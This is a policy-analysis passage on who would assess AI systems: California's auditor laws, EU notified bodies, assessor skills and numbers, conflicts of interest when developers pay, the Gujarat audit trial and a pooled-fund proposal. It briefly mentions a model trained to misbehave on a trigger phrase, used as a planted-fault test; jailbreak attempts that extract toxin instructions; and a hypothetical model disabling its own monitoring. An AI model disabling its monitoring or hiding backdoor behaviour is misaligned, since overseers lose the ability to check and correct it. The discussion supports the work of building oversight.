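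The independence rules are more specific than those in SB 813. Auditors cannot evaluate their own work. A firm cannot assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the matter under audit. Individual auditors cannot look for a job with the client during the audit, but they can accept one as soon as their part in it ends. An earlier version would have made them wait 12 months. Each report must state what the auditor could not examine and any important gaps in access or evidence, which should make it harder to present a limited audit as a complete one.

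The law treats accountants separately. A licensed accountant who follows the profession's own standards counts as meeting the law's rules on independence and competence. If an accountant breaks the law, the accountancy board investigates. The profession's standards require competence, but accountants wrote them mainly for financial work, and it is unclear how well the board could judge whether an accountant had tested a language model properly.

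The register will also cost money. The agency estimated that a July 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If registration fees had to cover $5 million and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 a year. That fee would be manageable for a large accountancy firm but could keep out a small specialist laboratory.

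### Other states and the fragmentation objection

Connecticut has chosen a pilot scheme with at most five IVOs. Officials could supervise so few bodies closely and compare their methods, though developers would have little choice between them. A bill in Ohio would introduce a licence for IVOs. Illinois has placed its requirement on developers instead, and large frontier developers there must undergo audits.

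Industry groups object that separate state schemes will fragment standards. A developer that sells in California, Connecticut and Ohio might face three sets of criteria and pay three assessors to examine the same model. The California Chamber of Commerce also argued that a register of AI auditors was premature without objective standards to audit against, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), a machine-written summary of the committee hearing.

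The fragmentation argument is plausible, but it does not yet fit California well. SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO, so differing criteria would at first burden assessors that apply in several states. The law also directs the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and to accept reports prepared for similar requirements, in both cases "to the extent practicable". If other states did the same, one assessment could serve several of them. Fragmentation would become a serious problem if states made assessment compulsory before agreeing on what it should contain.

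The Chamber's point about missing standards is harder to answer. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Until they are, a customer will learn from registration who the auditor is and which rules of conduct apply, but little about the quality of the audit.

### The European and Californian models compared

| | EU AI Act | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
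|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | An authority assesses the body's staff and procedures before it starts work | The state will assess applicants against criteria due by January 2028 | The auditor is responsible for having skilled staff; no examination before registration |
| Scope | Named products and biometric uses, combined with types of technology | Any AI system or model | Audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law |
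| Independence | No consultancy that conflicts with the work; no ties to the provider or its competitors | No control by the assessed company; no fees that depend on the result | No auditing of one's own work; a 12-month gap for the client's former staff |
| Losing authority | The national authority or the Commission can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation | The state can suspend or terminate the designation, under procedures still to be written | The state can remove the auditor after notice and a chance to correct the fault or contest the removal |

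Losing authority has different consequences in the two systems. When an EU body loses its designation, the companies it certified may have to stop selling unless another body takes over. This makes the threat of removal serious, but an authority may hesitate to remove a large certifier that hundreds of manufacturers depend on. A Californian IVO that loses its designation loses a mark of quality, but its clients can keep selling their models. If the state notices that an assessor's work is poor, it could therefore remove the assessor with little disruption.

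For frontier AI, each system lacks something the other has. The EU examines assessors before they start and gives their decisions legal force, but designates them only for particular high-risk uses. California's definition of an IVO is broad enough to include an organisation that assesses frontier models, but the state has not yet written the test of competence, and SB 813 lets developers decline assessment.

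## What expertise do assessors need, and where would they come from?

The Lyon company probably already employs some of the people it would need to certify AI. BSI (2026), commenting on the draft amendments to the AI Act, described established notified bodies in a similar position, because authorities had approved their staff for knowledge of medical devices rather than AI. BSI conceded that staff competence still needs checking, which is fairly credible because BSI sells assessments and wants an easier designation procedure.

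### The assessment team

The practitioners Groves and colleagues interviewed thought one person was unlikely to have deep knowledge of technology, law and risk management. They preferred a team of specialists to generalists who know a little of each. Such a team might have seven roles, though in a small organisation one person may fill two.

| Role | Work on the X-ray tool | Work on a frontier developer |
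|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning evaluator | Checks how the company trained the tool and whether test images leaked into the training data | Finds out what the model can do, including with software tools and repeated attempts |
| Statistician | Checks sample sizes and error rates, including for small groups of patients | Estimates how common a failure could be without showing up in the tests |
| Security tester | Tries to tamper with the images or the software | Attacks the model's safeguards and the systems that protect it from theft |
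| Domain expert | A radiologist judges which missed diagnoses would harm patients | A biologist, for example, judges whether an answer would really help someone make a weapon |
| Quality-system auditor | Follows complaints and software changes through the company's records | Checks whether staff followed the company's safety policy before a release |
| Lawyer | Turns the MDR and the AI Act into points the team can check | Does the same for audit laws and the developer's public commitments |
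| Lead assessor | Plans the work, resolves disagreements and writes the conclusion | Does the same, often with evidence that the team cannot publish |

The statistician may have to warn colleagues that if a model resists an attack in all 200 attempts, the attack could still have a success rate of up to about 1.5%. At that rate, someone who tried it 1,000 times might succeed 15 times.

The lead assessor's job is hardest when the specialists reach different conclusions. Suppose that after 3,000 attempts, a security tester gets a model to explain how to make a toxin. The biologist finds an error in the instructions that would ruin the result, but the lawyer points out that the developer had publicly promised to block all such answers. The lead assessor has to explain in the report both that the developer broke its promise and that the danger may be small.

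Few organisations employ all these people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that audit organisations fill the gaps through subcontractors or consortia. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) makes the same suggestion, but adds that one lead organisation should remain accountable. It also recommends including evaluators who know the setting where an AI system will be used. For example, a team that tests whether a system is accessible should include people with disabilities.

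### Skills that take months and skills that take years

An experienced engineer could probably learn the rules on independence, the relevant parts of the AI Act and how to sample a company's records within a few months, through a course and some supervised assessments. Radiology, statistics and security testing take years to learn. Noticing when a test has underestimated a model also takes long practice. A model that solves 2 of 20 hacking tasks with a plain prompt might solve 11 when the evaluator gives it better instructions, software tools and several attempts. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and a beginner might do too little of it and report the lower score.

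European Commission guidance on medical-device assessors gives at least two years' professional experience with the device or technology as an example of what they need, and concludes that notified bodies should usually hire people who have worked in the field. It makes sense to recruit people who already have the skills that take years to learn, such as reading X-rays, and then teach them to audit. The Lyon company could train a radiologist to follow an assessment procedure by next summer.

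This also affects who could move from medical AI to frontier AI. A quality-system auditor who has spent ten years examining complaint records at device makers could use most of that skill at a frontier developer. An evaluator of X-ray tools would have more to learn. One practitioner interviewed by Groves and colleagues described the methods for evaluating autonomous agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. That is only one person's estimate, but it suggests even someone who evaluates chatbots would need substantial retraining to assess agents.

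Trained assessors also need people at the assessed company who understand their work. CDEI cited cybersecurity as a field where problems arise because the engineers who build a system lack knowledge of assurance.

### "Going pro?" on training and certificates

Between November 2024 and February 2025, Groves and colleagues held 15 interviews for the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. They spoke to auditors, model evaluators, experts from standards bodies and training providers. Nearly all the interviewees saw some benefit in certifying practitioners or accrediting their firms, but they disagreed on who should do it, and many proposed their own organisation.

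The interviewees also described how a certificate could fail. Clients may not be able to tell a demanding certificate from one that "just looks nice". If experienced assessors don't bother to get one, holding a certificate could become a sign of inexperience. A certificate in general AI assurance might lead someone to accept work in a hospital or bank without understanding the field, but a scheme that is too specific will soon be out of date.

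The study makes seven recommendations, four of them about skills and standards. Those who run the profession should decide which skills every assessor needs and which only specialists need. Certificates should come in modular tracks, so that a security tester, for example, doesn't have to qualify in law. Governments should fund training and include assurance in their national skills programmes, and standards bodies should write both general and use-specific standards. The other three recommendations are to extend assurance to organisations that deploy AI, to show clients its commercial value as well as its role in accountability, and to develop a professional culture with its own ethics.

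The modular tracks fit the division of roles well. But the interviews are better evidence of what practitioners believe than of what would improve their work. Some interviewees came from organisations that sell training or certificates, and the study did not test whether certified assessors find more faults than uncertified ones.

### Ways to prove competence

Kalkar and colleagues describe one proposed credential, the "Certified Evaluation Professional". An assessor would earn it by showing that they can design an evaluation, apply the methods, interpret the results and recognise when the evidence does not support a conclusion. They would have to renew it periodically, as the International Association of Privacy Professionals requires holders of its main privacy credential to do every two years. An independent accreditor would check the body that issues the credential. An IVO would keep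 its designation only if its staff held valid certificates.

Kalkar and colleagues also propose proficiency tests like those in forensic laboratories, where analysts examine samples to which the test's organiser already knows the answer. In a blind test, the sample is disguised as routine work, because analysts may be more careful when they know they are being checked. An international standard, ISO/IEC 17043, sets requirements for the organisations that run proficiency tests.

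To adapt this method to product assessment, an organiser could write a technical file for an imaginary X-ray tool and plant an error in it, such as 300 test images that also appear in the training data. It would send this file and a second one without the error to ten notified bodies as ordinary applications. If six bodies found the duplicate images and two reported a serious fault in the file without the error, the organiser could estimate how often assessors miss a real problem and how often they report a false one. Ten bodies are too few for precise figures, but manufacturers and authorities would still learn more from such a result than from a list of the assessors' qualifications.

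A frontier version could use a model trained to misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Keeping the test blind would be difficult, because there are few frontier developers and an assessor would recognise an invented one. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. And as Kalkar and colleagues point out, someone can apply a method correctly and still draw a conclusion that the method cannot support.

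Groves and colleagues list organisations that already offer credentials: BABL AI and ForHumanity train and certify AI auditors, and the privacy association offers a credential in AI governance. Kalkar and colleagues, writing in autumn 2026, conclude that neither the criteria nor the institutions exist to accredit or certify AI evaluators. The two accounts are compatible, because anyone can sell a course and a certificate, but no recognised outside body has set criteria for them. The standard for running proficiency tests is available, but Kalkar and colleagues say that proficiency testing for AI evaluators still has to be built. Brundage and colleagues have proposed an accreditation programme for frontier auditors, with tiers and endorsements for specialisms.

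### How many assessors would the work require?

A rough estimate takes one line of arithmetic:

assessors = (assessments per year × person-days each + surveillance visits per year × person-days each) ÷ productive days per assessor

The law sets how often some assessments take place. If certificates last the full five years and 400 products receive or renew one each year, 2,000 certificates will eventually be in force. Each year, the 1,600 products that aren't receiving or renewing a certificate will need a surveillance visit. For frontier developers, Illinois requires an annual audit from 2028, and a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues also recommend reviews after major events such as the release of a new model. In the frontier estimate, these reviews replace surveillance visits.

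The table's figures for products, developers, releases, person-days and productive days are all assumptions. Productive days are the working days left in a year after holidays, training and administration.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productive days per assessor | 180 | 160 | 140 |
| **AI products** | | | |
| Full assessments per year | 200 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Person-days for each | 20 | 40 | 60 |
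| Surveillance visits per year | 800 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Person-days for each | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Assessors needed | 36 | 150 | 714 |
| **Frontier developers** | | | |
| Number of developers | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Audits of each per year | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Person-days for each audit | 300 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Release reviews per developer per year | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Person-days for each review | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Assessors needed | 11 | 63 | 493 |

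The middle case for products comes to 24,000 person-days, or 150 assessors. If a full assessment took 80 days instead of 40, the number of assessors would rise to 250. If surveillance took ten days per product instead of five, it would rise to 200. If there were twice as many products, it would rise to 300, so a notified body planning its recruitment has most to gain from a good forecast of demand. For frontier developers, auditing every six months instead of every year would raise the middle figure from 63 to 100.

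Even the high estimates are small compared with the staff of a nuclear safety regulator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had somewhat under 3,000 staff in the mid-2020s and oversaw fewer than 100 power reactors, along with fuel plants and other users of nuclear material. The middle cases add up to 213 assessors. If each assessor needed one manager, lawyer or support worker, the total would be 426, about a seventh of the Commission's staff.

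Enough assessors for the average workload over a year may still be too few at busy times. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have demanded very short turnaround times for outside evaluations. If four developers released models in the same week and each review needed 100 person-days within five working days, the reviews would occupy 80 people. The middle case has only 63 assessors, who also have the annual audits to do.

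The mix of skills also matters more than the total number of assessors. If a third of the 63 frontier assessors had to be machine-learning evaluators, 21 would be needed. The British AI assurance sector employs hundreds of times that many people, by the government's estimate, but most of its work does not involve finding dangerous abilities in a frontier model.

### Where the people would come from

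Most people with this expertise work for the companies that would be assessed, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026) that supports the FRONTIER AI Act. Kalkar and colleagues say that there are few qualified evaluators and that developers' staff overlap heavily with the evaluators they hire. Neither source gives figures. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes independent evaluation as growing but still young, even though Fathom promotes IVOs and might be expected to present the field as ready.

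Assessors of medical AI are in short supply too. Team-NB was already warning in October 2025 that too few organisations could review AI devices, as Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reported. Notified bodies have an interest in seeing the law phased in slowly, but some have also had to look outside for help. BSI brought in a Japanese company, Citadel AI, to support its assessments of complex AI products, according to Citeline's *Are Notified Bodies AI-Ready?*

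Hiring experienced people from developers would be quickest, but it creates conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Suppose an audit organisation hires 20 engineers, 12 of them from one large developer, and nobody may assess a former employer for two years. Only eight could then assess that developer, which probably needs the most scrutiny. If the organisation had hired four engineers from each of five developers, 16 could assess any one of them. A cooling-off period for auditors moving to developers would also discourage some engineers from becoming auditors, since it would limit the jobs they could take afterwards.

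Pay is a further obstacle, especially for governments. Kalkar and colleagues mention salary caps as one reason to consider placing the body that designates and oversees IVOs outside government. Suppose a public agency can pay a machine-learning evaluator $180,000 a year and a developer offers $450,000. Matching that offer for all 21 evaluators in the middle case would cost the agency about $5.7 million more a year. A government could afford that, but its pay rules might not allow the agency to pay evaluators more than its own director. Some people would accept less for the sake of the work. Groves and colleagues found that many practitioners had strong moral reasons for doing it, but warned that such motives can weaken under commercial pressure.

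Assessors from the same circles may also think alike. Kalkar and colleagues cite Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva (2026), who describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees, and a risk of an intellectual "monoculture". This would weaken the case for using several assessors. If three assessors each have a 30% chance of missing a fault, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7% if their mistakes are independent, but 30% if they always miss the same faults.

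The figure would lie somewhere in between, and nobody has measured it for AI assessors. Some agreement among experts is also good, because it can come from shared knowledge as well as shared prejudice. Kalkar and colleagues, all four of whom belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, have their own outlook. They argue in their paper that evaluation concentrates too much on catastrophic risks and too little on everyday harms. A team could reasonably include people who focus on each, since a biosecurity expert and a specialist in hiring discrimination would probably look for different faults in the same model.

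Assessors could also come from universities and campaign groups, which Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* lists as possible providers of assurance. Including them would widen the range of views, but perhaps not by much at first. Earlier surveys, summarised in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), found that auditing was concentrated in well-resourced settings and that people from poorer countries were under-represented among evaluators.

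### Can AI tools relieve the shortage?

Notified bodies have begun to use AI in their own reviews. At a conference in Lisbon in May 2026, Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD, a German notified body, described an internal system called IDAS (Al-Faruque, 2026, in *Euro Convergence*). TÜV SÜD trained it on files that manufacturers volunteered. It checks whether a file is complete, whether its passages are consistent with each other and whether the manufacturer refers to the right standards. GMED, another notified body, built an online application portal first and is now working on similar checks.

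These are simple tasks, so the savings may be small. Suppose an assessor spends 10 of the 40 days in a product assessment reading and cross-checking documents. If a tool halves that time but the assessor spends a day checking its output, the net saving is four days per assessment. Across 400 assessments, that would free ten of the 150 assessors. AI may also create new work. Erik Vollebregt, the lawyer who chaired the Lisbon panel, noticed that auditors who use AI ask more questions, as well as better-written ones. Manufacturers have to answer each question, and someone at the notified body has to assess the answers.

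AI could do more than this, but current rules limit how far certifiers can rely on it. UKAS and DAkkS, the British and German accreditors, state in their joint bulletin *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2026) that existing accreditation frameworks do not allow a certifier to delegate the final review of the evidence or the decision on conformity to an AI system. An advisory tool is acceptable if the certifier validates it, tells its accreditor about it and trains staff to detect its errors. The accreditors are particularly concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. AI therefore replaces some routine reading, but it increases the need for people with enough expertise to recognise when it is wrong.

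AI could save more time on frontier models, where testing makes up more of the work and other AI systems often already run the tests. If testing took up half of the assessors' time and AI did two-thirds of it, the number of assessors in the middle case would fall from 63 to 42. Assessors would still interview staff, examine records and decide whether a model's dangerous-looking answer is really dangerous.

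But the best tool for the job may be a model made by the company being assessed. The company could then influence its own audit, even unintentionally, and a model that grades a closely related model might share its blind spots. An assessor could use a competitor's model instead, or compare the results from both. Groves and colleagues also ask whether someone should certify the AI systems that evaluate other models. Planted-fault tests are one way to do this, and they would be cheaper for software than for people because an organiser could run hundreds of cases in a day.

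## Who pays for assessment, and can the assessor stay independent?

A developer can influence its assessor most directly by choosing it and paying its fees. This arrangement, called auditee-pays, is the usual one. In the EU, manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies. California lets IVOs charge the companies they assess, and Anthropic picked the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models.

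When the company being assessed pays, no new tax or agency is needed, and the supply of assessments can grow as soon as companies want more. But the assessor then has a reason to please the company, because it wants to be hired again. California forbids fees that depend on the assessment's result, but a company can still consider the result when deciding whether to rehire the assessor.

Suppose an assessor makes $200,000 a year in profit from one client. The client will stay for five more years if the report is falsely lenient and leave if it is honest, so an honest report would cost the assessor $1 million. If a false report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and the assessor would then lose its designation and $10 million in future profits, the expected cost of lying is only $500,000. If the chance were 20%, the expected cost would be $2 million, and the assessor would make more money by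 reporting honestly.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade the securities they sold. Kalkar and colleagues describe how a bank that could not get the top grade from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on the grades, and securities backed by risky mortgages collapsed along with the housing market. The US government had designated the agencies, but designation alone did not solve the problem.

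*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that suggest the rating agencies' financial interests affected their ratings, in addition to any misjudgment of the housing market. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

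In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. This presumably made it less costly for an agency to give a rating a bank disliked, but the bank could still choose a different agency for its next security.

### The trial in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who were supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the regulator.

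Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their certification for false reports. Despite these seemingly strict rules, some auditors were probably inventing their readings. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000.

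The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
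- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors, and found that 29% of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit, often just below it. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using more honest firms.

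Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

This is strong evidence that auditors' findings can depend on how they are chosen, paid and checked. But the researchers introduced the reform as a package, so they could not measure the effect of payment alone. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because higher pay without checks might not stop plants bribing auditors, and auditors who were checked but still chosen by the plants would have a reason to be known as lenient. If a levy paid for AI assessors but developers still chose them, it would copy only part of the reform that worked.

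The method would transfer more easily to the X-ray tool than to a frontier developer. A second laboratory could test the same version of the tool on the same images and compare miss rates. No comparable measurement exists for whether a developer's safety procedures are adequate, and two honest assessors might disagree. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the first year. If frontier AI had only three or four qualified assessors, random assignment would often send the same one back to the same developer.

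### Other ways to pay

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who collects | Who chooses the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy for the US audit regulator | Listed companies and broker-dealers | The regulator | The regulator inspects audit firms itself, but companies still choose their auditors |
| US drug-review fees | Drug companies, with taxpayers covering the rest | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | The FDA uses its own staff |
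| UK "skilled person" review | The financial firm under review | The reviewer | The regulator or the firm |
| Endowed trust | A company, in advance | The trust | People independent of the company, if the trust's rules ensure it |
| General taxation | Taxpayers | The treasury | A public agency |
| Insurance | The insured company, through its premium | The insurer | The insurer |

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. A levy funds this supervision, but each company still pays for its own audit. Copying this arrangement for AI would improve the supervision of assessors, but developers could still choose their own assessor.

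The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than in 2025, and its staff was due to fall from 864 to 817 (PCAOB, *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*). The levy fell from $375.9 million to $306 million (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). In November 2026 the board approved a further cut, to $350 million for 2027, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) still has to approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

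In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215–214 for a budget bill that would have defunded the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC (Journal of Accountancy, *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*). The Senate's parliamentarian ruled in June that the provision needed 60 votes, which made it almost impossible to pass (Flook (2025), in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*).

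A levy paid by companies does not free a regulator from politics. The SEC approves both the PCAOB's budget and its levy, and SEC chair Paul Atkins said the levy "functions as a tax" (quoted in King & Spalding, *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget*, 2026). The PCAOB must also hold back $20.6 million of its 2026 budget under a law meant to control federal spending (SEC, *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget*, 2026).

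**Drug-review fees and taxation.** A drug company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States must pay the FDA, a public agency, to review it. The FDA decides whether to approve the drug, and the company cannot choose a more lenient reviewer. For fiscal year 2027, the fee is $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

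The FDA has come to depend on these fees. They covered 7% of the cost of its prescription-drug programme in 1993 and 75% in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). For medical devices, the share rose from 11% in 2003 to 44% in 2023. By law, fees must add to public funding rather than replace it, and the FDA may collect them only if Congress keeps public funding above a set level.

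Every five years, the industry and the FDA negotiate targets for the programme, such as how quickly reviews should finish, and Congress has generally accepted the deal unchanged. Some critics fear that dependence on fees could make FDA scientists less impartial. An AI developer could gain similar influence without choosing its assessor, for instance by negotiating a deadline too short for thorough testing.

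The FDA's authority to collect the drug fees expires on 30 September 2027. The agency released proposed terms for the next five years in August 2026 (Akin, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*). After the November elections, a senior FDA official said the results were unlikely to affect renewal (RAPS, *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*).

Funding an assessor through taxes removes its dependence on industry, but legislators can cut the money every year. The FDA's budget for 2026 is $7.07 billion, of which $3.64 billion comes from fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). Since 2021, its fee income has grown by about 32% and its public funding by only 4%. The government has proposed cutting the public funding by $119 million in 2027 while raising fees by $209 million.

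**Skilled-person reviews.** The UK's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to pay for a review by an independent expert, appointed by either the regulator or the firm. A similar power over AI would let a regulator respond to a particular warning, such as a leaked report that a model had disabled its own monitoring, without funding permanent teams for every developer. But Kalkar and colleagues point out that someone would have to define when a regulator may order a review. If the developer appointed the expert, much of the original conflict of interest would remain.

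**An endowed trust.** Meta set up an irrevocable trust with an initial $130 million to fund its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions to remove or keep posts. The trust holds the members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before a contract ends early, so Meta cannot on its own dismiss a member whose ruling it dislikes. But Meta can stop adding money, which makes the board less independent in the long run. A developer could avoid this problem by endowing a trust large enough to cover its spending from investment income. At a 4% return, the trust would need $500 million to spend $20 million a year.

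**Insurers as buyers.** An insurer that covers harm caused by an AI system loses money if an assessment is too lenient, so it has good reason to hire a careful assessor. But it has no direct financial reason to care about losses it wouldn't have to pay for. If a policy covers up to $1 billion and an accident causes $50 billion of damage, the other $49 billion falls on someone else. Some insurers would rather exclude AI risks altogether. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions, and to require frontier developers that sell to government to have explicit cover.

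### The pooled fund proposed in November 2026

Kalkar and colleagues combine several of these arrangements. A law would require AI companies to pay into a common fund in advance, with fees based on a company's size and the complexity of its assessments. A fund administrator would collect the money and assign and pay the assessors. The administrator would sit within the public or private body that designates IVOs but have its own governance, with no role for developers or IVOs.

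IVOs would bid for each assessment by submitting a plan of what they would test and how. A committee whose members serve fixed terms and follow conflict-of-interest rules would oversee the choice. It would first compare the bidders' technical plans, staff and security, and consider price only for bidders that were good enough. A developer could object that an IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not choose another one.

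The administrator would pay when the IVO reached agreed milestones, whatever it found. IVOs would earn no bonus for finding more faults, since a bonus would give them a reason to exaggerate. The administrator would not need to see the findings. A public body would approve the fund's budget, and an outside auditor would check its accounts each year.

This is close to the Gujarat reform, because the developer neither chooses nor pays the assessor directly, and the designating body would recheck a sample of the work. However, the committee could choose assessors by competition, whereas the researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random. IVOs would then have to please the committee instead of the developer. That would be an improvement if the committee rewarded accuracy, but a government that appointed the committee's members could use them to favour assessors who shared its views. Choosing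 at random among the qualified bidders would reduce this risk.

### What would the levy cost?

Auditing ten frontier developers might take 63 assessors, under mid-range assumptions about workload. With one support worker for each assessor, the fund would have to pay for 126 people. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is about $443,000 per employee, including offices and computers. At that rate, the assessments would cost about $56 million a year.

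Kalkar and colleagues divide the fund into five accounts but do not say how large each should be. All the shares in the table are assumptions, including the 70% for assessments.

| Account | What it pays for | Share | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core verification | The assessments themselves | 70% | $56 million |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests and responses to incidents | 10% | $8 million |
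| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, proficiency tests, reusable methods | 10% | $8 million |
| Public reporting | Publishing combined findings | 2% | $1.6 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, appeals, financial audits | 8% | $6.4 million |

The total is $80 million. If frontier specialists raised the average cost per person to $600,000, the total would be $108 million. If the ten developers had combined revenue of $200 billion, the $80 million levy would be 0.04% of that revenue.

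Developers could easily afford the levy, but the fund would depend heavily on a few of them. Suppose fees are proportional to revenue, and the largest developer pays 40% ($32 million), the second 30% ($24 million) and the third 15% ($12 million). The other seven share the remaining $12 million. If the largest developer challenged the law in court and withheld its fee for a year, the protected reserve would cover only a quarter of the shortfall. If the rest came out of the core verification account, that account would fall from $56 million to $32 million, enough for about 36 assessors instead of 63.

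Ten companies contribute to this fund, but its funding is as concentrated as if 3.6 companies paid equal shares. Economists measure this kind of concentration by adding up the squares of each payer's share, and 3.6 is one divided by that sum. The PCAOB, by comparison, collects from thousands of companies.

The fund could limit each developer's share to 25%. The three largest would then pay $20 million each, and a refusal by any one of them would do less damage. But the seven smallest would pay about $2.9 million each instead of $1.7 million. Alternatively, the fund could build up an extra reserve equal to the largest developer's yearly payment of $32 million. Saving this over four years would add 10% to the levy without shifting costs towards the smaller companies.

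A reserve would protect the fund from a late payment, but not from a campaign by its largest payers to repeal the law. Charging a fee on each certified product would spread the funding across more payers. At the PCAOB's cost per head, 150 product assessors and 150 support staff would cost about $133 million a year. With 2,000 certified products, the annual fee would be about $66,000 each, and a manufacturer with 40 products would pay 2% of the total.

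### Other safeguards

An assessor may have more to gain from selling advice than from the assessment. If it charges a developer $500,000 for an audit and hopes to sell the same developer $5 million of consultancy, it has a strong reason to keep that developer happy. The US law that created the PCAOB bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to stop IVOs from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

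They also endorse a rule against assessing a company in which the assessor or a close relative directly owns shares. This would exclude many former employees of frontier developers. Cooling-off periods don't fully address the problem, because an engineer could wait two years and still own shares worth millions. An assessor could require new staff to sell their shares, though shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

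Brundage and colleagues would also require disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. These rules cost little and are worth having under any payment system. But Gujarat's old system also had strict rules, and they did not stop false reports. So rules of conduct are a weak substitute for changing who chooses and pays the assessor, at least where nobody regularly rechecks the work.

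### Would a levy slow assessment and entrench incumbents?

Drug-review fees had the opposite effect on speed. In 1992, when Congress introduced the fees, the FDA took an average of more than 29 months to review a new drug. The median approval time is now 12 months for a standard application and 8 months for a priority one, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). This compares an average with a median, and the Chamber, a business lobby, was arguing for renewal of the fees. Still, the improvement is large, and extra staff are an obvious explanation for much of it.

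Under a pooled fund, someone would still have to choose an outside assessor, a step the FDA does not need. Developers could fairly complain if this took six weeks for each new model. The administrator could avoid most of the delay by assigning each developer an IVO for a year at a time, so that a team was already in place before a release. It would then have to rotate the teams to keep them from getting too close to the developer.

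A levy could protect large developers from smaller competitors, depending on how the law sets the fee. If the ten developers split the $80 million fund equally, each would pay $8 million. That is 1.6% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but 0.01% for one with $80 billion. If the fee were instead 0.04% of revenue, the smaller company would pay $200,000. The FDA can waive or reduce its fee for a small business submitting its first drug application, and an AI fund could do the same for a developer's first model.

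The committee could also favor established assessors over new ones because they have more experience. Kalkar and colleagues propose using one of the five accounts for grants to new entrants, and rotating work or holding competitions among qualified IVOs. The committee could also pair a new IVO with an experienced one for its first few assessments, which would cost more at first but give the fund more assessors to choose from.

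## How long has it taken to build assessment capacity before?

Even a well-funded scheme needs time to recruit assessors, approve them and let them learn the work, and earlier schemes give some idea of how much. The EU's replacement of its medical-device rules is the best documented, because notified bodies have reported their applications and certificates several times a year since 2021.

### Medical devices in the EU

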